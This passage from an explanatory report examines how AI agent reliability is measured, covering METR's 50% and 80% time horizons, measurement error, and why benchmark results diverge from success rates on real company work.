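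The study is also limited because it used only one harness for each set of tasks and tested no models newer than the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. More recent models may differ. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol diagnosed system failures much more consistently than GPT-6 Luna. Errors in the test questions can also distort the results. Of the 50 original customer service tasks, 24 contained errors. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, nearly all the agents looked more predictable, partly because an agent that is confident in a right answer seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

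### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

The best-known measure of progress expresses difficulty as the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how it works. The evaluators run a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve that relates success to human working time. Such a curve has the form

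chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. In February 2026, estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 and a half hours at 50% success but only 63 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.53. If the curve kept that shape, the task length for 99% success would be about nine seconds, but that extrapolation is too rough to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

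Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% figures may come from measurement error. If evaluators misjudge how long tasks take people, some hard tasks look short and some easy ones look long, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length. An analysis by METR (2026) concludes that this would generally make 80% horizons too short, and 50% horizons too long for the most capable models. Correcting for it might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

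On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model may always succeed on some and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Luck therefore explains at most about a third of the variation in its results on those tasks.

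The horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a 20% chance of exceeding 40. In March, Cotra, who had by then joined the evaluators, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked too low. After a correction to the method, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that by November GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase in a year.

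A tenfold increase in the horizon would reduce failures on everyday work by much less than tenfold. According to its curve, Opus 4.6 fails 20% of tasks that take a person 63 minutes. If its 50% horizon grew tenfold and the curve kept its shape, it would fail about 7% of them. That is a large improvement, but someone checking the work would still find about one failure in every 14 tasks.

### Why the answers differ

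OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at work its own researchers give them. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is much lower than the success rate of about 80% that a model should achieve on three-hour tasks if it had a 40-hour time horizon and its success declined with task length as Opus 4.6's does.

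Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at the 80% level, where the task lengths extrapolated from time-horizon results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated those horizons from the models' scores on a general index of capability. A gap in this direction is to be expected, since benchmark tasks are self-contained, with complete instructions and a program to check the result, while tasks in a company depend on earlier conversations, unfamiliar code and what a colleague actually wanted.

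METR (2025) found that automatic tests overestimated what an agent could do, compared with a fuller review of the same code that included its documentation and whether a project could accept it as it stood. A time horizon based on automatic tests can therefore include answers that pass but aren't useful.

The type of work matters at least as much as its length. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that, in OpenAI's October data, agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. The average success rate can therefore change even if the agents don't. If a company had only these two types of task and raised the share of training-run checks from 20% to 40%, its average would rise from 36% to 47%. The rate may also rise as researchers learn which tasks are worth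 handing over, or fall as they become more ambitious.

Measured reliability also depends on how human help is counted. OpenAI's 46% counts only tasks that agents finished alone. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours. Counting those tasks as successes would make the agents look more capable, while counting them as failures would ignore useful work.

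The doubling at OpenAI could even look like a decline if measured by outcome consistency. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task, a rise from 23% to 46% would lower its outcome consistency from 0.29 to about 0.01. It would complete twice as many tasks, but users would find it harder, and in fact almost impossible, to predict which ones.

Progress seems slowest where no program can check the answer. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but the evaluators' staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026)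 reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capability.
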